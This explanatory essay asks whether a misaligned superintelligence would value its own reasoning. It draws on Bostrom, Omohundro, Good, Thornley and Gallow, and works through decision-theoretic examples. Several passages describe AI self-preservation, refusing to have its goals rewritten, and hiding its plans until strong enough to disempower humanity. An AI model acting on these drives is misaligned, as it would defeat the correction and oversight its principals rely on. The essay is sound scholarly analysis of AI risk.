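# Would a Misaligned Superintelligence Value Its Own Rationality?

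## What it means for an AI to value its own rationality

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. Most writing on misaligned superintelligence is about what such a system would do to people. A narrower question is whether it would care about how well it thinks, and in particular about avoiding mistakes that are disastrous by the standard of its own goal.

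Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, in the sense that it always picks the act it predicts will lead to the most of them. It runs on a single power station. It calculates that it can melt the station down for steel now, because a second station will be ready before the stored power runs out. Melting the station down can't be undone, so if the calculation contains a mistake, the machine stops and paperclip production ends for good. The machine could spend a few days checking the calculation first, but would it care to?

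The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Paperclips are a deliberately dull choice. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that nobody is likely to build such a system, and that paperclips don't stir emotions as curing cancer or winning wars does. The machine is an extreme case of misalignment, which comes in degrees. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned too.

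### Three things the question can mean

People who ask whether an AI would "value rationality" may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the AI would be good at reasoning. The second is whether it would value good reasoning as a means, working to keep its reasoning sound because it expects to get more paperclips (or more of whatever it wants) as a result. The third is whether it would value good reasoning for its own sake, and so keep working to be accurate even when accuracy brought it nothing else.

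An ordinary chess program is good at reasoning but does not value it in either way. It searches positions more deeply and accurately than any human player, but its only options are chess moves, so it never checks its own search for bugs or resists being replaced with a worse version. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess robot that can act in the world and rewrite itself. He argues that it would work to improve its own algorithms, because better algorithms win more games. The two machines might play equally good chess today, but the robot has options that affect its own reasoning and can foresee what those options would do to its results.

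Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people, usually starting from Thomas Kelly's 2003 definitions, which a Harvard course handout titled *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) reproduces. A person is epistemically rational when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and doesn't believe what it makes improbable. She is instrumentally rational when she takes the means to her ends. Kelly denies that epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality in the service of a goal of knowing things because, as *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains, someone can lack the goal of believing the truth and still be epistemically rational. For example, a woman who overhears the result of a match she had hoped to watch later will rightly believe it, although she would rather not have known.

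An AI can also be strong in one kind of rationality and weak in the other. The paperclip machine might plan flawlessly from an overconfident belief about the second power station, or it might have accurate beliefs and plan badly. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which includes some epistemic skill. This definition doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would reason well about everything, because Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. A system could beat every human at nearly every task and still have a blind spot, possibly in the decisions where errors do the most harm.

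An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and anything else has at most instrumental value for it, as a means to that goal. The paperclip machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, so if it cares about checking its calculations, it cares because checking helps it make paperclips. The difference between valuing reasoning as a means and valuing it for its own sake matters when reasoning is no longer useful. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that valued thought for its own sake would count that as a loss, but one that valued thought only as a means would not object if the rock served its goals.

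### What a check is worth

Whether it cares is then partly a matter of arithmetic. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the machine gives a 10% chance that its calculation is wrong. Melting the station yields 1,000 million paperclips if the calculation is right and none if it is wrong. A check costs 10 million paperclips in lost production and always finds a mistake if there is one, in which case the machine keeps the old station and makes 600 million. In millions of paperclips:

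Act at once: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900

Check first: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 − 10 = 950

The check would lose the machine 10 million paperclips and save an expected 60 million, so the machine checks. It would skip the check if the loss were more than 60 million, or if it thought a mistake was sufficiently unlikely. At a 1% chance of error, the check would save an expected 6 million paperclips and still lose 10 million, so the machine would melt the station at once.

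These probabilities are the machine's own estimates. If the true chance of a mistake is 10% and the machine puts it at 1%, it correctly concludes from its beliefs that checking isn't worthwhile, and one time in ten this ends production forever. The machine made that estimate with the same reasoning the check would have examined. An agent can therefore sincerely value good reasoning as a means and still skip the check that would have saved it.

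Formal decision theory calls the quantity in this example the value of information. Bostrom summarises it as the expected value of the best decision made with the information minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. Before subtracting the resources used to get the information, this value is never negative, and it is zero if the information would not change any decision. Bostrom warns that the model rests on idealisations that often fail, including the assumptions that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. He also describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use its spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and keep testing for as long as no other act has higher expected utility. It would appear to have a passion for accuracy, even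 though it places no final value on accuracy.

If the machine melts down its only power station by mistake, it commits a catastrophic error, meaning a mistake that causes a very large and irreversible loss by the standard of the agent's own goal. Such an error need not be catastrophic for humans. If an arithmetic mistake led the paperclip machine to shut itself down, the people nearby may well be better off. Humanity could also lose everything without the machine making any error, because turning the whole Earth into paperclips would serve its goal. Some mistakes would be catastrophic for both, such as wrecking the industry on which both the machine and the humans depended. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists avoiding fatal mistakes during learning among the problems that safety researchers must solve. It judges which mistakes are fatal by the designers' goals,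 so a different set of mistakes would be fatal by a misaligned agent's goals.

Many of the largest errors an AI could make would probably come from self-improvement, in which an agent changes itself or builds a successor to become more capable. Omohundro observes that a better algorithm improves performance for the rest of the agent's future, while a change that subtly alters its goals does damage for just as long. A faulty change may also impair the abilities the agent would need to notice the fault.

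### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. An agent can search for effective plans in pursuit of any goal, so its skill at searching does not determine what its goal is. The thesis does not address how hard it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal, and Bostrom allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom includes scientific curiosity among the traits that nobody can safely assume a superintelligence would have, so high intelligence does not guarantee that an agent values good reasoning for its own sake.

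*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) does not accept the separation. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute divide between the abilities an agent uses to reach its goals and the values it uses to choose them, a divide that classical decision theory builds in from the start. This objection counts more against the likelihood of a paperclip maximiser than against its possibility, and Bostrom's thesis asserts only the possibility. Whether better reasoning would eventually change such a machine's goal is a separate dispute.

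Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better technology, more resources and cognitive enhancement. If the thesis holds for cognitive enhancement, an AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to compute digits of pi would both have reason to want better reasoning.

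Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. He has no doubt that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He is objecting to the claim that AIs will seek power over humanity, where such competing values plausibly matter a great deal. They seem to matter less for reasoning, since few values would stop an agent from checking its own calculations. But an agent may still fail to pursue what would help it because of cost or ignorance, as happened at the power station. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. That is reassuring for agents that already reason well, but it also implies that the agents with the most to gain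 from better reasoning may be the least able to recognise its value.

The thesis may also be of limited use for prediction. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it will predict much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Predictions about reasoning face a similar problem. Bostrom grants that which cognitive abilities are useful depends on the agent's final goals and situation, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge.

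### Where the question comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. If those in turn designed still better ones, the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave humans far behind. Good was hopeful about building the first such machine, and thought humanity's survival depended on doing so early. His argument establishes that the machine could improve on its own design, but leaves open whether it would have any reason to.

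Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to approximate rational economic behaviour. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom adopted the underlying idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among humans, yet no one would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) reduced the argument to a short list of incentives: better hardware, better software, a better model of the world, and retention of the agent's present goals. Having a better model of the world amounts to epistemic rationality, which the list includes purely as a means to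 an end.

### Why the answer matters for risk

Everitt and colleagues note that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. Carefulness would widen that advantage, because a misaligned AI that checked its plans would be less likely to move against humans before it was strong enough, and less likely to give itself away. Even Thorstad, who thinks the case for power-seeking AI is unproven, grants that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing the plan. An AI that overrated its own position might try too early and fail, which would give people a warning.

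Carelessness is also dangerous because a misaligned AI could harm humans even when doing so is against its own interests. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and vastly greater strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe for humans. The paper considers four cases: humans can impose credible sanctions on the AI, the AI must compete with rivals for what humans produce, it has no rivals, and, in the bleakest case, it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. In all but the last, the AI's own interests give humans some protection. But that protection depends on the AI foreseeing the sanctions or working out what it would lose by harming humans. For example, an AI that misjudged how much its paperclip factories depended on human workers could kill the workers and then find that it could no longer make paperclips.

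## Omohundro's argument that a self-improving AI will want to be rational

In a 2008 paper, Omohundro argues that an AI would try to get better at predicting the effects of its actions without being told to, whatever its goal and however it was built. He assumes a system that has goals, can predict some of the consequences of its actions, and chooses the ones it predicts will best serve its goals. A neural network, a theorem prover and a program bred by simulated evolution could all fit that description.

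### From having a goal to repairing oneself

Like the chess robot that can rewrite itself, such a system has reason to look for lasting improvements to its own code or hardware. It also has reason to study itself, because it can't tell helpful changes from ruinous ones without knowing how it works. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent this. If they gave the AI a revulsion at editing its own code, it could build a second system without the revulsion, or write new algorithms in a layer on top of the old code.

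A self-improving AI needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, and it will use its current goals. Later versions may lose goals that are only implicit in a tangled program when they change it further, so the AI has reason to write its goals out clearly. Its goals may also compete. For example, a chess robot that must also play checkers has to divide its practice time between the two games. One way to do so is to give every outcome a number for how desirable it is, which economists call a utility function. When the robot is unsure what its acts will lead to, it can compare their expected utilities.

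An agent that already maximises expected utility will reject a change that would make it stop doing so, because it will calculate that the change lowers its expected utility. This is close to a tautology, and it explains only why a rational system would stay rational. For systems that are not yet rational, Omohundro argues that if some part of the system can roughly foresee consequences and weigh them against the system's goals, that part will favour changes that make the rest of the system do the same. He concludes that self-modification mostly makes systems more rational.

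Omohundro allows two exceptions. An AI that gave some of its hardware to another agent whose welfare it cared about would have less computing power to reason with, but might still be better off by its own values. And an AI with a mistaken picture of the world might accidentally do better after a change that made it less rational. Omohundro sets the second case aside because predicting how an AI will change itself means looking at the change from the AI's own perspective. But this limits his whole argument, since the AI removes the irrationality it estimates is worth removing, and that estimate may be wrong.

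No real system could become fully rational. Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, estimates that computing the best action directly takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computations, where S is the number of possible sensory states, A the number of possible actions and N the number of steps to plan for. If all three are ten, that is 10^21 computations. Planning for twenty steps instead takes 2 × 10^41, which would occupy a machine doing a billion billion computations a second for about six million billion years. The post argues that a system that made the best use of limited computing power would still show the drives if it were powerful enough. But such a system has to keep some of its irrationalities, so it needs a way to decide which ones are worth removing.

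### Paying to go round in circles

Economists traditionally defend expected utility with axioms they think any rational agent should accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) thought this gave little support to a prediction about AIs, since a system that evolved in some complicated way need not obey them. He asked what an agent would lose by breaking the axioms. All computation and physical work use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Omohundro called a flaw a vulnerability if it made an agent use up these resources and get nothing it wanted in return.

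Omohundro's simplest case is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Such an agent would drive round the three cities until it ran out of fuel. A trader could also profit from it. Suppose the agent owns a flat in Palo Alto, has $900, and will pay $5 to swap its flat for one in a city it prefers. The trader swaps it into San Francisco, then into Berkeley, then back into Palo Alto. The agent preferred each new flat to the one it gave up, but it now has its original flat and $15 less. After 60 rounds it has no money left. The textbook chapter *9.1 Preferences and Utility* calls this a money pump and notes that, with enough rounds, the agent's payments can exceed any finite amount.

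Omohundro says that a self-improver has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if doing so does not use too many resources. Suppose the agent would lose $900 to the trader, and repairing its preferences costs $100. If it is certain to meet the trader, the repair saves it $800. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance of meeting the trader, its expected loss is $45, and it does better to leave the flaw alone. The agent also has to choose which of the three preferences to reverse. Reversing any one would break the circle, so its wish to keep its money gives it no reason to choose one over another.

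An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money too. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Omohundro says there is a theorem that an agent with neither vulnerability must behave like the rational agent of economics, with one utility function and one set of probabilities.

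Avoiding Dutch books is much easier than being accurate, though. An agent could be 99.9% sure of a false theory and give a 0.1% chance that the theory is false. Its probabilities add up to 100%, so nobody can construct bets that are guaranteed to lose it money. An AI could remove every inconsistency that Omohundro describes and remain badly overconfident.

### Evolution, markets and foresight

Other agents also push an agent toward rationality by exploiting its mistakes. A trader who finds someone's circular preferences will exploit them, and a predator will exploit its prey's predictable mistakes. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would go further than markets or evolution do. He gives the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, the birds that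 ignored them would have had more offspring and the habit would have died out. But evolution corrects only the mistakes that animals make in the conditions they live in, whereas an AI can look for weaknesses that have not yet harmed it.

The contrast seems right about timing, but Omohundro overstates it in saying that the AI will consider all possible vulnerabilities. It can consider only those it can think of. Natural selection doesn't have this limit, since a bird that flies into bumpers has fewer chicks whether or not anyone understands why. But selection works by eliminating individuals, and if a lone AI makes a catastrophic error, no others are left to pursue its goal. Only foresight can help with such errors, and a superintelligence without rivals would also have no one to expose its smaller mistakes.

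### What a perfect check is worth

An agent with consistent beliefs still needs a reason to go and collect evidence. I. J. Good supplied one in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is why the value of information is never negative before costs. In symbols, where e is a result the evidence might show, a is an act and EU is expected utility:

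Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a given e)

Both sums run over the possible results, and each "max" picks the best act. The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is at least as large because, after looking, the agent can still choose the act it would choose now, and it will switch only when the result makes another act better. So for each result it expects to do at least as well as it would by keeping the original act, and the same must be true on average. The proof assumes that looking takes no time or resources and does not alter the outcomes (by alerting a rival, for example). It also assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusion from what it sees.

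Consider a plan that gains 100 if the agent's model of the world is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong, while waiting gains 0. At 90% confidence the plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so without more evidence the agent waits. A perfect check would let it go ahead only when the model is right, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The check therefore raises its prospects from 0 to 90. The figures for other levels of confidence are:

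| Confidence in the model | Value of the plan | Best option without a check | Value with a perfect check | What the check adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −450 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | −10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 45 | 45 | 95 | 50 |
| 99% | 89 | 89 | 99 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98.9 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 1 |

The check is worth most to an agent that can barely decide whether to act, and its value falls quickly as the agent's confidence rises. Suppose the true chance that the model is right is 90%, but the agent puts it at 99.9%. The agent values the check at only 1, so if the check would use resources worth more than 1, the agent will refuse it and go ahead with a plan that is really worth −10. With the check, its prospects would have been worth 90, an improvement of 100. An agent with accurate confidence would gain slightly less from the check, because without it that agent would have waited.

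A larger possible loss can make up for a good deal of overconfidence. If the agent would lose 100,000 by being wrong instead of 1,000, a 0.1% doubt would make the plan worth slightly less than nothing, and the agent would value the check at 99.9. Since catastrophic errors involve very large losses, an agent that cares about its goal can have good reason to check even when it is almost sure. But this works only if the agent recognises how much it could lose and keeps some doubt. A later section looks at errors that an agent's model leaves out altogether.

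### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

Bostrom counts cognitive enhancement among his convergent instrumental goals, but he is more cautious than Omohundro and does not expect agents to remove every flaw. An agent with inconsistent probabilities loses little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or has a general policy against betting. It may even gain by saving the effort of making all its beliefs consistent.

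Every decision under uncertainty is arguably a kind of bet, so nobody can have a policy against betting. Omohundro's example is a driver choosing between two freeways without knowing the traffic. A bookmaker would choose bets that exploit the driver's inconsistencies, but the traffic doesn't depend on them. Inconsistent beliefs will sometimes lead the driver to take the slower road, and the loss may be too small to justify overhauling the driver's reasoning.

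Some agents would have reason to avoid knowledge. Bostrom mentions agents whose final goals include being ignorant of something, and agents that gain an advantage over others by not knowing. For instance, an AI that could not work out the code to its own vault would be a poor target for blackmail. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store. Yet Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be extremely valuable to an agent whose goals have no natural limit and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent could gain enough power to shape the whole future according to its preferences. A paperclip maximiser on the verge of superintelligence would fit that description, so his exceptions seem least likely to apply to the systems that people worry about most.

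### Could have the drives, or very likely would

The post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's starting point. A chess program searches through chess moves, and its designers defined its goal in terms of those moves. More computing power would let it search more deeply, but could not lead it to consider seizing hardware or threatening a grandmaster, because its goal has no meaning outside chess. This argument works for an ordinary chess program. However, the author concedes that a program whose options extended into the world could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes, and a superintelligence is very unlikely to be limited to moves in a board game.

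In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separate a weak claim, that an AI of some generic design could develop Omohundro's drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They think his paper supports the weak claim well, since every step leaves the AI better at achieving its goal. They think the strong claim needs more support, and they use humans as a test case. Humans do not maximise expected utility, many make no effort to reason better, and some have opposed learning on principle. The Puritan John Cotton warned that the more learned people were, the better they could serve Satan. If AIs could have any motivation that humans have, then defenders of the strong claim must assume either that AIs will generally have different motivations from many humans, or that these humans would also acquire the drives if they became superintelligent.

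Some of this human evidence is weaker than it looks. A person who drinks at a party gives up some reasoning ability for the evening to get something she wants more, as we would expect if she valued reasoning only as a means. Humans also can't rewrite their brains, so the most rewarding improvements are not available to them. Cotton is a better counterexample, although even he objected to learning because of what he thought it would lead to.

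Armstrong and colleagues also argue that an AI might have good reasons not to become a strict maximiser. If it wrote its values into a utility function and left one out, it would afterwards sacrifice that value for the smallest gain in any of the others, and might never get it back. An AI that did not understand itself well could reasonably decide that this was too risky. Its irrationality might also expose it to only small losses, which would give it little reason to change. People, for example, buy overpriced extended warranties, but few of them lose money to the same trick again and again. A group of agents might also agree to give up some individual rationality to stay on good terms.

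These objections count against the prediction that an AI will turn itself into a maximiser. They are weaker against the prediction that it will care about making good decisions, since an AI that declines to rewrite its values because it might lose one of them is thinking carefully about a mistake it could not undo. But an AI may have a reason to want better reasoning without acting on it. The next section discusses J. Dmitri Gallow's test of the step from having that reason to acting on it, using an agent with random desires.

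### Can an agent avoid exploitation without maximising anything?

Other critics say that an agent can avoid pointless losses without maximising expected utility. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends the link between the two, and begins by asking why an AI would care that a theory is popular with academics. Like Omohundro, it looks for an answer in what an agent loses by making inconsistent decisions.

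The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the connection. He points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems usually cited prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if it maximises expected utility. They do not prove that an agent that breaks one of the axioms must end up worse off than it could have been. His main example is the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them.

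An AI could want both paperclips and stamps but have no rate of exchange between them. It might have no preference between 50 stamps and either 100 or 101 paperclips. If it holds 101 paperclips, it may swap them for 50 stamps and then swap the stamps for 100 paperclips, losing a paperclip for nothing. But Thornley observes that the AI can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up 101 paperclips, it refuses to take 100 and keeps the stamps. It loses nothing, even though it still has no rate of exchange and so isn't maximising expected utility.

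John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent misses out on gains. They picture it as several parts with different goals, each able to veto a trade. In the present example, the stamp part would veto giving up 1 stamp for 1,000 paperclips, and the paperclip part would veto giving up 1 paperclip for 1,000 stamps. If the two offers are equally likely, both parts would expect to gain by agreeing in advance to accept whichever one comes up. Enough agreements like this would give the AI something close to an exchange rate between stamps and paperclips. The reply assumes that the AI can foresee such offers and commit in advance, which seems fair for a superintelligence but doubtful for weaker systems.

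Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), also examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximises expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks the reasons it fails help show how to model advanced AI. The claim that an AI will maximise expected utility also risks being trivial because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, a sufficiently complicated utility function can explain any sequence of decisions. The agent that drives endlessly round San Francisco Bay might simply enjoy driving, in which case it wastes nothing. We can therefore use Omohundro's argument to predict behaviour only if we already know roughly what the agent wants.

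This dispute affects how much an AI would value evidence, because Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Lara Buchak showed in *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering* (2010) that agents who give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes can decline free evidence because it might mislead them. Such an agent would still welcome a free check that cannot be wrong, like the one in the table. But real checks can be wrong, so an AI that did not maximise expected utility might turn down evidence that, by Good's theorem, an expected utility maximiser would look at.

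### Why the value is only instrumental

At every step of Omohundro's argument, the AI improves its reasoning because it expects to get more of something else it values. On his account, a memory's only purpose is likewise to help the system make better decisions later. A rational system would therefore keep what it learned about a dangerous tiger, but it might erase an experience that will never be relevant again, even if the memory is accurate.

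The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies this thought to curiosity in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI started out with something like human curiosity, which MIRI thinks is unlikely. On reflection, it might prefer to replace that curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what further information is worth. More generally, MIRI argues that an AI will fix only what it currently counts as a flaw. If its standard is getting more paperclips, a liking for discovery is a flaw because it sometimes leads to useless discoveries.

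The replacement would usually be an improvement, but the earlier example shows how it could go wrong. Suppose running the perfect check reduces the agent's payoff by 5. The overconfident agent calculates that the check is worth only 1, so it skips it and is left with a plan worth −10. A curious agent with the same false confidence might run the check anyway, and its real expected payoff would be 90 − 5 = 85. If that agent then reviewed its own habits, it would calculate that its curiosity loses it 4 every time it runs such a check, and so it would have a reason to remove its curiosity.

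## Gallow's test of the argument on an agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that better cognition would be valuable for an AI to have from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it. He argues that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis conflates the two. Being a billionaire, for example, would help most people get what they want, yet few people try to become one because it would take years and would probably fail. Whether an AI should pursue better cognition likewise depends on the drawbacks and risks of the pursuit and on what else the AI could do. Only the claim about pursuit lets us predict how an AI will behave.

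Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Suppose the trip takes 20 minutes, and the AI could shorten it by one minute if it first spent an hour improving its route planning. Doing so would delay the milk by 59 minutes. But the AI might still check its plan. If there is a 10% chance that the store is closed, and finding it closed would add 20 minutes, then a one-minute phone call would avoid an average delay of two minutes, so it is worth making. The AI can therefore have a reason to avoid a mistake without having any reason to become smarter.

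Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could improve itself so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires, and the orthogonality thesis is a reason not to do that. This is a good answer if the drawback is that the agent dislikes being modified. It is less convincing if the drawback is the time and energy required, because a more capable agent could probably use less of both, whatever its desires.

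### An agent that could want anything

To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia. He starts with a list of "worlds", meaning all the ways that history could go. A desire function D gives each world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. Sia then values an act A at

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

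where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A. Sia always chooses the act with the highest value.

We don't know which desire function Sia has, so Gallow spreads probability over all of them in a way meant to favour none. Every world has the same expected score, and its actual score is equally likely to be a given amount above or below that average. Knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. Gallow then describes a decision with n possible acts and asks how likely Sia is to choose each one. He counts an act as a convergent means if that probability is above 1/n. This is a weak standard, because an act that Sia has a 2% chance of choosing from a hundred options would meet it.

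Gallow proves in Proposition 1 that for any two acts A and B with different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour A and infinitely many favour B. An AI that wants to be destroyed, for example, has no reason to protect itself. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims only that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by 1,000 and infinitely many are not, but that doesn't make the two kinds equally common. Gallow therefore needs a result about probabilities, and he proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. This means there is no bias in a single choice between two acts, and biases appear only when there are more possibilities.

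### What Sia tends to do

Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can paint a wall red, paint it blue, or toss a coin to decide between green and yellow. The coin toss is worth the average of the scores for green and yellow, and an average of two scores is less likely to be extremely high than a single score. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia will choose red about 35% of the time, blue about 35% and the coin toss about 30%. If the third option instead picked at random from a hundred colours, its share would fall to about 25%, which Gallow proves is the lowest possible for any act in a choice of three. For the same reason, red and blue are more likely than the coin toss to be Sia's least favourite option.

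Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between making paperclips and making stamps, and someone offers to rewrite its desires so that it will certainly choose stamps. The three possible futures are that Sia refuses and makes paperclips, refuses and makes stamps, or accepts and makes stamps. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia refuses two times in three. Gallow thinks the same mechanism applies in many other decisions, though not all.

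Finally, Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize has a 10% chance of being its favourite, so Sia waits on the first day 90% of the time.

### Why better reasoning is not on the list

Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. How much an act leaves to chance has no fixed connection with whether it makes Sia smarter. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't know what it will choose once its reasoning has changed. But enhancement may also lead to more choices, which would count in its favour. When discussing this conflict with readers of his 2023 draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a long and complicated decision.

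Checking a fact is different from enhancement, because Sia often knows in advance what it will do with the answer. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and Sia gets a paperclip if it calls the coin correctly and a stamp if it doesn't. Without looking, Sia has an even chance of each. If it looks first, it can guarantee the paperclip by calling correctly or the stamp by calling wrongly. If it cares only about the prize, it does better by looking, whichever prize it prefers. If it also has random desires about looking, the decision has the same structure as the one about the wall, with two certain outcomes and one gamble, and Sia looks about 70% of the time.

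Tarsney proves a more general version of this result. He represents an agent's power by the set of gambles over final outcomes that it can bring about, and shows that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a path that strictly enlarges this set. Free information never shrinks the set, for the same reason that it never lowers expected utility in Good's proof. Tarsney says the same is true of cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from evidence it already has. Sometimes the agent will run a small risk to get a larger set. But he grants that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, as when the AI with the milk has to spend an hour on better planning.

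### Do these biases amount to care about catastrophic error?

An agent that dislikes gambles and keeps its options open need not be careful, because Gallow measures what an act leaves to chance only by the probabilities of its outcomes, not by how bad they are. He squares the probability of each outcome, adds the squares and takes the square root. An act with one certain outcome gets the highest score, 1, and a lower score means that more is left to chance. An act that is certain to ruin everything Sia wants therefore also scores 1.

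The paperclip machine is again deciding whether to melt down its only power station. If it acts at once, it has a 90% chance of getting its new station and a 10% chance of stopping forever. If it checks first, it has a 90% chance of getting the new station and a 10% chance of keeping the old one. Both acts score √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.91, so the bias towards certainty does not favour checking, even though checking removes the risk of stopping forever.

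The bias towards later choices does better here, since a machine that has stopped has no more choices to make. However, Gallow shows that it can also favour recklessness, because it draws Sia to acts that might lead to many choices, even when they might also leave it with none. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With up to nine rounds available, Sia has ten possible plans, nine of which involve playing at least once. If it is equally likely to adopt any of the ten, it has a 90% chance of playing.

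The bias towards keeping its desires protects Sia from one kind of catastrophic error, an accidental change of goals. But we can't learn much about mistakes in reasoning from any of the three biases, because Gallow assumes that Sia is ideally rational. Sia never miscalculates, and the model takes Sia's probabilities as given. Sia can therefore lack information, but it can't refuse a check it badly needs out of overconfidence.

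### Better than doing what?

Nathaniel Sharadin raises another difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will be hired if he does nothing and rejected if he does anything else. Doing nothing plainly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

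Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. This weakens many claims about convergence. Someone is more likely to achieve almost any goal by eating people than by eating poison, but that should alarm nobody unless those are his only options. Similarly, acquiring enormous resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but acquiring enormous rather than moderate resources would not help someone who only wants a stick of gum.

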